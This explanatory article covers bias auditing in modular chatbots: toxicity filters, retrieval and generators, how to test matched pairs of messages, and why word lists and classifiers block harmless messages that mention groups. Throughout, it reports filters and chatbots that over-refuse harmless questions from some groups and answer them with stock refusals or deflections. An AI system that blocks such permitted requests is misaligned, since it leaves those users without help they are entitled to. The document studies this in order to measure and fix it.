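# Bias in modular chatbots: toxicity filters, retrieval, generation and how to find the component responsible

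## What a modular chatbot is and what counts as bias in it

A modular chatbot, or modular dialogue system, answers messages by passing each one through several components, or stages. A typical system has a filter that looks for abusive or unsafe text, a retrieval stage that fetches documents or database records, and a language model that writes the reply. Each component has its own input and output. Government departments and universities use these chatbots to answer questions about their rules and services.

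The alternative is an end-to-end chatbot, in which one model learns to turn a message directly into a reply. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) surveys the dangers of that design. Large language models have since blurred the line between the two designs. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the functions of the traditional modules remain, including understanding a message, managing the dialogue and looking up answers, but the boundaries between the modules are now less clear.

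Bias in a chatbot is a difference in outcome between groups of people. Any component can introduce such a difference, but the user sees only the final reply.

### One message, stage by stage

Suppose a woman writes to a government chatbot: "My wife and I are having a baby. Can we both go on the birth certificate?"

The input filter reads the message first. It may be a word list, a trained classifier or a guard model, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A filter that looks for offensive or unsafe language is called a toxicity filter. If it flags the message, the later stages do not run, and the woman gets a stock reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that."

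If the message passes, the system decides whether to search for documents, which this question requires but a greeting would not. A model then writes a search query, perhaps "birth certificate female couple", and the search can't use any detail the query leaves out. An embedder turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. The search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The generator, the language model that writes the reply, receives the message and these documents. An output filter then checks the draft. If it flags the draft, the woman gets a stock reply, possibly the same one she would have received if her message had been blocked.

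*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gives a compact notation for the middle of this process. For a message x, the retriever R_k selects k documents, a function T joins them to the message, and the language model M produces the reply y:

y ~ M(T(x, R_k(x)))

The input filter classifies x alone. The output filter classifies x and y together, so the wording of a question can affect how it classifies a harmless answer.

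Builders arrange the components in different ways. For example, the system in *DCD* (2026) checks each query against a list of stop words, then checks the first 150 tokens (word fragments) of the reply while the generator is still writing the rest.

### Three designs

Task-oriented chatbots, which book tables or find doctors, are the simplest to follow. *Step by Step to Fairness* (Su, Qian and colleagues, 2023) divides one into three components, and then divides the system's bias among them: a model that turns the message into a database call, the database, and a model that writes the response. In one example, a user asks for a female psychiatrist in Fremont. The database call contains the city and the type "psychiatrist" but not the gender. The database returns a Charles Dennis Barton, Jr, and the chatbot recommends him. When the researchers changed "female" to "male", the call asked for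 the type "male therapist", the database returned nothing, and the chatbot replied, "I couldn't find any results." That response was accurate, since the result was empty. The errors were in the database calls, the first of which left out the gender while the second put it in the wrong field.

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for open conversation, in 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) list its nine modules in *BlenderBot 3*. For each message, the system decided whether to search the internet and whether to consult its long-term memory of the user. If it searched, one module wrote the query, an outside search engine returned documents, and another module extracted a passage on which to base the reply. If it used neither search nor memory, it picked out a relevant entity from the conversation. A last module wrote the response. One language model did all of this except the search itself,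 so the modules shared a single set of weights. A control code in the model's input marked the current task.

BlenderBot 3 checked both the user's message and its own drafted reply with a safety classifier and a list of keywords, which were separate from that model. If either check flagged either text, the chatbot changed the subject with a non sequitur. For medical topics and intent to self-harm, it used prepared messages instead.

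A current example is GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the British government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes its design. A language model called the question router sorts incoming messages into categories, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy for each. The retrieval stage finds pages by meaning and then re-ranks them, giving more weight to some types of document. The generator answers from those pages, or gives a partial answer if they do not cover the whole question. One set of safety checks, called guardrails, runs before generation and another runs after it.

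The transparency record from the UK's technology department, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, lists the system's components as of October 2025. Pattern matching rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number. The search index holds about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 pieces. Amazon's Titan model is the embedder and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is the generator. The developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, describes the remaining checks. One call to a language model checks whether the user is trying to break the system's rules and returns pass or fail. Another checks the drafted answer against a numbered list of forbidden content, such as personal data or political rhetoric, and returns the list numbers of any it finds.

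GOV.UK Chat's filter is a general language model given written instructions. Guard models such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are trained specifically for filtering.

### When a difference between groups is a bias

Measuring bias requires an outcome that someone can count, such as the share of messages that get a helpful reply. The gap, or disparity, is the difference in that outcome between two groups:

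gap = (rate for group A) − (rate for group B)

If 90% of messages that mention Christians get a helpful reply and 80% of otherwise similar messages that mention Muslims do, the gap is ten percentage points. Researchers usually estimate this gap with matched pairs of messages that differ only in the group they mention.

One odd pair of replies proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. A difference in how it treats users has to be measured across many replies. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes an ambiguous request to which ChatGPT suggested either education projects or engineering projects, in proportions that shifted with the user's name. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the difference between the names disappear.

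Differences in how a chatbot treats groups are also not always harmful. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects questions whose right answer depends on the group. For example, American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab. A chatbot that gave both applicants the same answer would be wrong about one of them. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks reviewed in the paper are based on the assumption that a model should treat all groups alike.

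Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, like the one about headwear, from questions of value. They hold, for example, that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist. A toxicity filter built on that view would deliberately treat the first insult more strictly, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences the right answer requires, and then investigate the remaining gaps, where some people get worse help than others with the same need, or get a demeaning answer.

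### How a group enters the conversation

A user may belong to a group without saying so in the message. Eloundou and colleagues studied names, which ChatGPT can keep in its memory and use in later chats. They call fairness towards the person chatting "first-person fairness", to distinguish it from fairness towards people an AI system ranks, such as job applicants. A stored name is available to a generator with access to memory but not to a filter that reads only the current message, which matters when looking for the cause of a bias.

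The message may instead mention a group, in which case every component, including the input filter, has access to that word. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models used as content moderators, includes a sentence that begins "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing i ever had to do" and goes on to call the experience freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged this harmless sentence, but Gemma-2-9B did not. The writer presumably belongs to the group, but the same kind of error can affect a teacher or a parent who asks about someone else.

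Dialect is a third route, because a user may write in a group's dialect without naming any group, and the spelling and grammar still reach the filter, the embedder and the generator. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and found that it gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minoritized English dialects, and that typing errors made the difference larger.

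Stated and implied identity can have different effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-12B refused far more often when a profile stated the user's race than when dialect signalled it. That comparison covers 706 prompts on which the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so it does not give the refusal rate in ordinary use. Together with the Rufus audit, it suggests that a dialect may bring a user fewer refusals from one model and poorer answers from another, so test results for one way of conveying identity may not hold for others.

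### Unequal service and unequal portrayal

A chatbot provides unequal service when it works less well for one group, by blocking their messages more often, finding fewer documents for them or giving them less accurate answers. Portrayal is unequal when its replies contain stereotypes about the group or express pity for it, even if they are otherwise as useful as the replies other people get. The two need separate measurements because a system can have one problem without the other.

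Several recent experiments found that chatbots can treat users differently by identity without refusing to answer any of them. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a LLaMA model for career advice on behalf of users with different identities. Neither model refused anyone, and replies averaged between about 145 and 155 words for every identity, but their tone varied. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) also found no refusals when people seeking mental health support disclosed an identity. However, 39 of 50 replies to users with a stated LGBTQIA+ identity mentioned it, often to explain the person's distress or as part of the advice. When replies mentioned a stated straight identity, they did so briefly and the advice didn't change. One person who had disclosed only her gender got a reply that assumed she was bisexual and treated her whole problem as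 one of sexual identity.

The largest of these comparisons of access is *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), which gave six models posts by people with suicidal thoughts. With one exception, the models' refusal rates for writers who disclosed a marginalized identity and those who disclosed a majority identity were within 2% of each other, and no model refused more often because the identity was marginalized. The choice of model mattered much more. Phi-4-mini recognized the risk of suicide in 50% of cases and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 96% to 98%. The researchers separately measured whether replies presumed that the identity was a cause of the distress, which refusal counts can't show.

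All of these experiments tested language models, but a complete chatbot may put its own filter in front of the model. Equal access to the model is therefore not evidence of equal access to the chatbot.

### False alarms and misses

A filter can flag harmless text (a false alarm) or let harmful text through (a miss). The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, uses the standard names for these errors, false positive and false negative.

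Real counts are available from a university chatbot. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, tested an assistant that answers students' questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. Its guardrail exists to refuse things like personal course recommendations and requests for private data, so it is not a toxicity filter, but the arithmetic is the same:

| | Guardrail refuses | Guardrail lets through |
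|---|---|---|
| **Harmless question** | 1 (false alarm) | 14 (correct) |
| **Unsafe question** | 12 (correct) | 2 (miss) |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, here 1 in 15, or about 7%. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through, here 2 in 14, or about 14%. With so few questions, one more false alarm would double the false-alarm rate.

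A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a large gap between groups. For example, a toxicity filter might check 1,000 harmless messages, 50 of which mention being gay. If it flags 10 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950, its overall false-alarm rate is 2.9%, but the rate is 20% for messages that mention being gay and 2% for the rest. Over-suppression means blocking or deflecting harmless text because it mentions a group. A gap in the miss rate causes a different harm, because it leaves one group more exposed to abuse than another.

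Both rates depend on people's judgments about which texts are harmful. *GLiGuard* reports that many of its model's apparent false positives were texts that the benchmark labelled safe but that arguably should have been flagged. Disputed labels like these in an audit's test data can affect the rates it measures.

### One bland reply, many possible causes

A user who gets "Sorry, I can't help with that" cannot tell which component caused it. In *Carolina Guide*, the chatbot can refuse because the first component detects a prohibited question before retrieval, because no document scores above the similarity threshold, or because the guardrail rejects a finished draft.

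Some chatbots are designed to show the same message for different problems. The building-management assistant in *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) returns one fixed statement of its supported topics for both off-topic requests and messages it cannot interpret. If its router failed on a message in an unfamiliar dialect, the user would get the same text as someone who had asked about football. The GOV.UK team's design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), shows that the team considered telling users which guardrail an answer had failed, but chose a single message for the first live pilot, largely to save time and cost. The team noted that false positives would need particular attention.

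BlenderBot 3's non sequiturs were even harder to recognize because they did not look like refusals. Users of the largest version marked 1.15% of its messages "Off Topic / Ignoring Me", the most common complaint. That label covers both messages in which a safety check changed the subject and messages in which the generator went off topic.

A chatbot may also have filters that its builder did not install. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models, which developers reach through a company's servers, come with safety mechanisms such as input and output filters. A refusal that seems to come from the generator may therefore come from one of these filters.

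Separating these causes requires a stage log, which records what every component received and returned for one message. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions, answers and the details of individual model responses for 12 months, and *Carolina Guide* logs every intermediate decision. Torkian and Zhou tested their guardrail with 30 questions, one more than the table shows. They left one out because the assistant had refused it after a failed search, without the guardrail making a decision. A student could not have distinguished this from a refusal by the guardrail.

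## Measuring the gap between groups in the whole system

An auditor first tests the complete chatbot as users encounter it, because a difference inside one component may disappear before the reply, and the auditor will use later tests to explain any difference in the replies. The auditor chooses an outcome, writes matched pairs of messages, sends both versions through the full system, logs each stage of every run, and tests whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce.

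### Running the test

Stock refusals are the easiest outcome to count because the builder knows their exact wording, so a program can find them by matching text. A person or a model has to judge accuracy, tone and stereotyping. Eloundou and colleagues measured several such outcomes for ChatGPT: the quality of replies on nine criteria, harmful stereotypes, and any feature, such as simpler language, that appeared more often in one group's replies. The auditor should choose the outcome before the run, because someone who tries twenty outcomes and reports the one that differs may well have found noise.

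*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) gives a compact definition of a matched pair. G is a fixed text generator, x_i is everything in the request except the group, and a is the group:

pair i = (G(x_i, a_A), G(x_i, a_B))

For a modular chatbot, G has to be the whole chain from the input filter to the output filter. Only the group may change between the two runs, so the auditor clears any stored memory of the user, runs the two versions close together and in random order, and makes sure that nobody updates the search index or a model in between. Because replies to the same input can vary, the auditor should run each version several times.

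The same paper warns that this design does not by itself establish counterfactual fairness, the condition that a person would have received the same treatment if they had belonged to another group. Swapping a word changes only the message, but a person who had lived as a member of another group might have asked a different question.

The stage log shows where the two versions part. Take the woman who asked whether she and her wife could both go on the birth certificate, and pair her message with the same question about a husband. An invented log of that pair might read:

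| Stage | "My wife and I…" | "My husband and I…" |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | score 0.31, pass | score 0.04, pass |
| Search query | "birth certificate female couple" | "birth certificate parents" |
| Search results | 2 relevant pages | 5 relevant pages |
| Draft reply | partial answer | full answer |
| Output filter | score 0.62, block | score 0.05, pass |
| Final reply | stock refusal | full answer |

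The output filter issued the refusal, but the search had already found fewer pages for the female couple, and it is unclear from the log whether the filter would have passed a more complete draft. The rules for registering a second mother may differ from those for a father, so different answers could both be right, but refusing to answer only one couple would be wrong.

The log should record scores as well as verdicts, because a filter score that rises from 0.04 to 0.31 between the two messages in a pair is a warning even when both pass. It should also record the version of every component and an identifier that links the two messages in each pair. When the input filter blocks a message, the later stages leave no entries. An auditor comparing search results should therefore use only pairs in which both messages reached the search stage. Otherwise, the comparison will use different questions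 for each group.

Outsiders usually have no such log. Wang (2024), in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describes BiasAsker, a program that asked ten commercial systems and models questions to measure their bias about 841 social groups. Such questioning can show that a system is biased, but not which component is responsible.

### Where the pairs come from

Templates give the most control. The auditor writes a sentence with a blank, such as "Hi, I'm a [group] parent", and fills the blank with one term after another. If the results differ, the term is the cause. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, used this method to build HolisticBias, a very large set of test sentences. They point out that a word list makes it easy to trace a problem to a particular term, but that the choice of terms also determines which groups get tested. Template sentences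 are also short and stilted, so few of them resemble what people ask a government or university chatbot, and they give the retrieval stage little to search for.

Rewriting starts from real conversations and changes the group they mention. Smith and colleagues list earlier projects that did this with simple swapping rules or with trained models. The result keeps the user's actual need and most of the original wording, but the rewriter makes mistakes of its own. "Her" can become "his" or "him" depending on the sentence, and a message that now describes a Christian may still mention a mosque. Someone has to read a sample of the pairs before trusting them. (The same tools are useful again in tracing a gap to a component.)

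A language model can also write both halves of a pair from scratch. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with 1,508 combinations of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. The researchers' first instructions produced sentences that did not pair up. The model wrote usable pairs only after they added numbered steps and a worked example.

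One way to measure the gap is to change only the user's name and keep the message the same, a method that comes from research on hiring. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent fictitious applications to employers and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, also varies names, using six per case to cover three racial groups and two genders. Testing race and gender together can expose a gap that affects, say, only Black women, which separate averages for race and gender might hide.

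A name test can miss a lot of bias in a modular chatbot. An input filter that never receives the stored name gets identical text in both runs, so it cannot produce a gap. An auditor who used only this test could conclude that a filter is unbiased even if it blocks every message containing the word "lesbian".

Stating the identity in the message avoids that problem. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" immediately before each request and varied age, gender and nationality to make eight versions. The filter processes this text, but real users seldom introduce themselves that way.

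None of these methods varies the style of writing. Eloundou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, since people in different groups write differently and about different subjects. A test for dialect bias, like the audit of Amazon's Rufus, needs pairs of prompts that differ in wording and don't mention the group.

### HolisticBias and BlenderBot 2.0

HolisticBias (2022) is still a useful example because Smith and colleagues ran one chatbot with and without its search component, though the chatbots they tested are long out of date.

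The Meta researchers collected 594 terms along 13 axes, including ability, religion, nationality, body type and sexual orientation. They brainstormed a first list, added words with similar meanings, and asked more than two dozen people, many of them from the groups in question, for corrections and additions. They left out slurs and added eight invented words, such as "blicket", to test how a model handles unfamiliar terms. They combined every term with nouns such as "grandmother" and with 26 templates to produce 459,758 sentences, including "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother."

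Each chatbot wrote at least 240,000 replies. A classifier then estimated how likely each reply was to belong to each of 217 styles, such as "sympathetic", "curious" or "envious". Smith and colleagues had considered a sentiment score, which runs from negative to positive, but found it too coarse because a pitying reply and a warm one can get the same score.

Their main measure is called Full Gen Bias:

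FGB = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_s Var_d(p̄_tds)

Here p̄_tds is the average probability of style s in the replies to term d in template t. The formula takes the variance of that average across the terms, adds up the variances for the 217 styles, and averages the result over the T templates. The published figures are multiplied by 1,000. If half the terms drew replies with an average sympathy probability of 10% and the other half 2%, the variance would be 0.0016, and sympathy alone would add 1.6 to the score. A score of zero would mean that every term drew the same mix of styles.

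These are the results for the larger version of BlenderBot 2.0, known as 3B. The rows below the full score give the part of it that comes from each group of related styles:

| BlenderBot 2.0 3B | With internet search | Without search | After bias tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full score** | 8.89 | 9.01 | 6.74 |
| Sympathy | 2.77 | 2.99 | 1.15 |
| Envy | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Curiosity | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
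| Confusion | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Care | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Sympathy contributed the most. When a user mentioned being hard of hearing or being an autistic father, the chatbot answered, "I'm sorry to hear that." It responded with confusion to a non-binary user. An older chatbot, DialoGPT, scored only 3.04, and the smaller version of BlenderBot 2.0 scored 7.46.

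Turning off internet search changed Full Gen Bias by about 1%, so most of the differences in tone on these sentences must have come from elsewhere in the system. This is weak evidence about retrieval in general, because many of the templates are greetings or opinions, which give a chatbot little reason to look anything up. The score also measures the tone of a reply, not whether it is correct or complete, so it might not change at all if a search engine returned good pages about Christian funerals and poor ones about Sikh funerals. With search on, sympathy varied slightly less and envy slightly more, but the near-equal totals hide these changes.

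For the bias tuning, the researchers labelled each training reply by how closely its style matched the style typical for the term in the prompt, retrained the generator on the labelled replies, and then asked it for low-bias replies. The full score fell by 24%. Retraining without the labels raised the score to 10.82, so the labels produced the improvement.

But the scores for envy and hate rose. Smith and colleagues suspect that copying was part of the cause. The share of replies that repeated the test sentence word for word rose from 17.3% before tuning to 20.0% after. For sentences that combined "I hate" with a term for deaf people, it rose from 25% to 100%. An auditor who looked only at the full score would have approved a model that repeated hateful statements about deaf people more often than before.

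Full Gen Bias also leaves out the safety check. BlenderBot 2.0 attached a warning marker to replies that might be offensive, and the researchers removed the marker before scoring. If a product blocked those replies, its users would see different output from what was scored. Eloundou and colleagues give the extreme case of a chatbot that never responds, which has no name bias. An auditor therefore needs a count of blocked replies alongside the style score.

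### OpenAI's test with users' names

Eloundou and colleagues collected 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent between late 2023 and January 9, 2024, and sorted them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They then had six OpenAI models generate new replies as if users with different names had sent the same prompt. The gender test used 30 names, each shared by more than 500,000 Americans born since 1960, at least 98% of them of the same sex. The race tests used another 320 names. The researchers replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

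GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. Chance alone produces some of these. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of all pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. The score therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

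net rate = (stereotypical pairs) − (reversed pairs)

In this example it is zero, as it should be.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no statistically significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. Across 100,000 prompts, the quality of GPT-4o-mini's replies differed by gender by less than 0.1% on every criterion.

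Stereotype rates also depended on whether the name came from ChatGPT's memory or from Custom Instructions, a profile written by the user. Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory. An audit should therefore supply the name the same way the real product does.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* lists further limits, including that not everyone gives their name and that the study covered only two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The replies came from models running under ChatGPT's standard instructions, so the low rates are evidence about the generator and its use of a stored name, not about any separate filter.

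OpenAI has since made the test shorter and harder. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), a document about the model's safety, OpenAI describes conversations that open with "Hi, I'm [NAME]" and continue with a request such as "Write a fairytale." It selected more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. Because these prompts are about ten times harder than normal traffic, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. That factor is based on an older model's weaknesses, and the test may miss a newer model's stereotyping on other kinds of prompt.

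The name now appears in the conversation, so an input filter could read it, but only if the test includes one. Developers often leave such filters out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company ran its safety evaluations with challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, so that the model had to meet the company's standard unaided. That makes sense for testing a generator, but it cannot reveal a filter that blocks one group's harmless messages. *AgentFairBench* comes closer to testing the whole system, because it varies the software around the model as well as the user's name. None of the earlier benchmarks in its comparison do that.

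### How many messages are enough

Suppose a chatbot blocks 2% of harmless messages that mention one group and 4% of those that mention another. An auditor usually wants 80% power, which means detecting a gap of this size in four audits out of five, and 5% significance, which means reporting a gap in only one audit out of twenty when none exists. If the two sets of messages are unrelated, the number needed in each is

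n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first bracket holds the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, the result is about 1,140 messages per group, or 2,280 in all. At similar block rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of messages needed.

Matched pairs can reduce the number, because only the pairs in which the chatbot blocks one version and passes the other carry information about the gap. The usual method for counting them is McNemar's test. How much it saves depends on how often the chatbot blocks both versions of the same message:

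| Of the messages blocked for group A, how many does the chatbot also block for group B? | Pairs blocked only for B | Pairs blocked only for A | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0% | about 390 |
| Half | 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| No more than chance | 3.9% | 1.9% | about 1,140 |

A fixed classifier that reacts to the topic as well as the group will probably fall near the top of the table, because a message about drugs may trigger it in either version. If the refusals come from a generator that answers unpredictably, the saving may disappear. An auditor can find out by running a small pilot.

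Suppose that in an audit of 1,000 pairs, the chatbot blocks 30 only for group B and 10 only for group A. The gap is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time if the chatbot treated the groups alike. The interval is worth reporting even when the test finds no significant difference, because an audit of 100 pairs can easily miss a gap that affects thousands of users.

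These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same template are not. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* generated messages for four age groups from each context, which gave six possible pairs. Because these pairs share messages, they hold less information than six separate pairs, so the researchers grouped them by context in their statistical tests. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 pairs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement in the top row rises from 390 pairs to about 1,130. Writing more templates therefore helps more than filling the same ones with more nouns.

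Testing many groups also produces false positives. If an auditor compared all 594 HolisticBias terms with a baseline at 5% significance, about 30 would appear to differ even if the chatbot treated every group alike. Eloundou and colleagues guarded against this in their search for differing features with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A stricter threshold requires more messages, and HolisticBias has only about 770 sentences for the average term, enough to detect a gap between 2% and 4% at the usual threshold only if the blocks overlap a good deal. It is therefore better to choose a few groups in advance and test each with enough messages.

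### When the judge is biased

The main mistake to avoid when measuring the whole system is scoring the replies with a toxicity classifier. If the classifier reacts to the names of groups, its own bias becomes part of the result.

Smith and colleagues ran their test sentences through one such classifier, which Meta researchers had trained to detect offensive language in conversations with chatbots. The sentences were harmless, except those with hostile templates or insulting terms. In the template "I'm [a person of this kind]", the average probability of being offensive was no more than 0.023% for terms such as "long-haired" and "with a PhD". "Gay" scored between 20% and 30%, as did "stinky" and "drug-addicted". Scores were much higher in the template "I love [people of this kind]". Sentences about people "with a limb difference" scored about 75% and those about people with dementia scored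 99% or more, while those about people with a PhD scored below 2.5%.

These errors can create a false gap in an audit. Suppose a chatbot never insults anyone, and one reply in five repeats the name of the user's group. The classifier flags 25% of harmless replies that name group A and 1% of those that name group B, and makes no other mistakes. It will mark 5% of replies to group A and 0.2% of replies to group B as offensive. The auditor will report a gap of nearly five percentage points, all of it caused by the classifier.

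BlenderBot 2.0 copied whole test sentences in its replies, including the demographic terms. The offensiveness classifier marked 13.0% of its replies as offensive before the bias tuning and 14.2% afterwards, but Smith and colleagues caution that the classifier's reaction to the terms themselves complicates this comparison. For the style classifier, they had replaced every mention of the term in a reply with "left-handed" before scoring it. This masking removes the most obvious cue but not related ones, since a reply about sign language still indicates that the user mentioned deafness.

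An auditor can check the judge by having it score the same harmless reply several times, changing only the group named. Any difference in the scores then comes from the judge, not the chatbot. Audits of guard models use similar sentences to test filters. The chatbot's own output filter is a particularly poor judge because it has already removed the replies it would flag, so it will flag almost none of those that remain.

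A general language model needs the same scrutiny. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which reply had gone to which group, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the labels, contradicting its first judgment. They then hid the labels and asked the model which reply would stereotypically go to which group. They also showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour whichever reply comes first.

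Even after these changes, GPT-4o's reliability depended on which groups were being compared. The researchers asked people to rate about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison and correlated their ratings with GPT-4o's, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. On that last comparison, which had 43 pairs, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69. An auditor who had checked GPT-4o against people only on gender would not have known how poorly it rated the replies for Hispanic and white names.

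## Why toxicity filters block harmless mentions of groups

When the stage log shows that a toxicity filter blocked only one message of a matched pair, the auditor needs to know why the filter reacted to the group. The cause depends on how the filter works, so a fix for a word list may not help with a trained classifier or a guard model.

### Word lists

A word list blocks any text that contains a listed string of characters. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes word lists as the standard way in 2017 to keep chatbots away from racist language. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day it was posting racist and anti-Semitic abuse learned from users. Other developers found it hard to believe that Microsoft had apparently not used a word list.

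One public blocklist for Twitter bots, wordfilter, rejects any draft tweet that contains a listed string. Developers list the stems of slurs to catch their variants, but the stems also match harmless words. "Pakistan" and "homogenous", for example, each begin with a four-letter slur. Wordfilter's creator, Darius Kazemi, was "willing to lose a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'" to avoid missing slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues object that Pakistan is a whole country, and that a chatbot using this list makes its people and their descendants abroad invisible.

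Suppose a woman asks a government chatbot which documents her Pakistani mother needs for a visa. If the toxicity filter uses a word list that includes "Pakistan" and "Pakistani", an input filter blocks the question, and an output filter discards every draft answer that names the country. The same question about a Norwegian mother passes both filters. A word list gives the same result every time, so one pair of questions that differ only in nationality is enough to expose the fault. The builder can then find the entry responsible by reading the list.

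A filter that matched only whole words would no longer block "Pakistan" for containing a slur, but it would still block "queer", which some people use as an insult and others use to describe themselves. It would also block someone trying to report what a neighbour shouted at them. Schlesinger and colleagues add that racism does not depend on particular strings, so avoiding them does not teach a chatbot to talk about race.

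Builders still use word lists, as the 2026 chatbot in *DCD* does, and they have a reason to make the lists too broad. A missed slur can embarrass a company in public, as Tay did, while few people hear about a blocked question.

### How a classifier learns to link a group with abuse

Developers train a classifier on comments that people have labelled abusive or harmless. Suppose they have 10,000 comments, and 100 of them contain the word "gay":

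| | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contains "gay"** | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| **Does not** | 940 | 8,960 | 9.5% |
| **All comments** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The probability that a comment with the word is abusive is

P(abusive | "gay") = 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

Suppose a toxicity filter's training data includes 100 comments that mention a particular group, 60 of them toxic and 40 harmless. Flagging every comment produces 40 mistakes and passing every comment produces 60, so training favours flagging them all. A better classifier would use the surrounding words to tell the toxic comments from the harmless ones, but 100 examples may be too few to learn that from.

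Short harmless messages that mention a group are the most likely to be blocked. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence shows why. It starts with the overall odds of abuse, 1,000 to 9,000, or 0.11, and multiplies them by a ratio for each word, which is the word's frequency in abusive comments divided by its frequency in harmless ones. "Gay" appears in 6% of the abusive comments and 0.44% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 13.5, so it raises the odds to 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The other words in "I am a gay man" are about equally common in both kinds of comment, so they change the odds little. If the writer goes on to ask about birth certificates, in words that together are five times rarer in abusive comments than in harmless ones, the odds fall to 0.3 and the probability to 23%.

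The 60% figure is accurate for the forum that supplied the comments. But on a government chatbot, perhaps one in a hundred messages that mention being gay is abusive, and a filter that relies on the forum's figure will also block the 99 harmless ones.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this fault in real classifiers, which gave "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, and had 127,820 labelled comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They counted how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, which makes it possible to estimate the probability for each term:

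P(toxic | term) = P(term | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(term)

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied probability that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
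| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

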